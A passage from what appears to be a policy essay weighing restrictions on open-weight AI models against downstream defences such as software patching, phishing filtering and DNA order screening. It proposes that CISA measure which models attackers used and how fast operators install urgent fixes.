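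CISA could help settle the question for cybersecurity by recording which models attackers and defenders used in real incidents. One story about Hugging Face and one about South Korean banks are too few to show a pattern. If most attackers used older tools or closed models, restricting weights would prevent few attacks. If the FTC found that open-weight models had done little for competition, a restriction would also do less harm.

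### The case for downstream defences

Governments can also reduce harm without controlling models. NTIA thought the most effective measures would often be downstream of the model weights, such as fixing vulnerable software, filtering phishing emails and restricting dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever its developer is based. In the June order, Trump told Homeland Security and CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

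Downstream defences also make better use of the time before open models catch up. CISA can warn operators as soon as testers find a new ability, without waiting for a new law or for every agency to agree. With a four-month lag and four weeks of testing, operators would have 13 weeks to prepare, compared with the one week left before a restriction in the first case above.

But many operators can't fix their systems in 13 weeks. A small water company may have no security staff and may run equipment it can't switch off for repairs. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA protects people only if enough suppliers do it, and a new vaccine takes much longer than 13 weeks. Removing a fake sexual image comes too late to undo all the harm to the person in it.

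CISA could test this argument by measuring how long hospitals and utilities take to install urgent fixes. If most need six months, a four-month lead time is too short, and the case for delaying the release of dangerous abilities gets stronger. If most need two weeks, patching could prevent much of the harm without any limit on weights. For biology, the equivalent measures are the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen and how often a hostile buyer could get around the checks.
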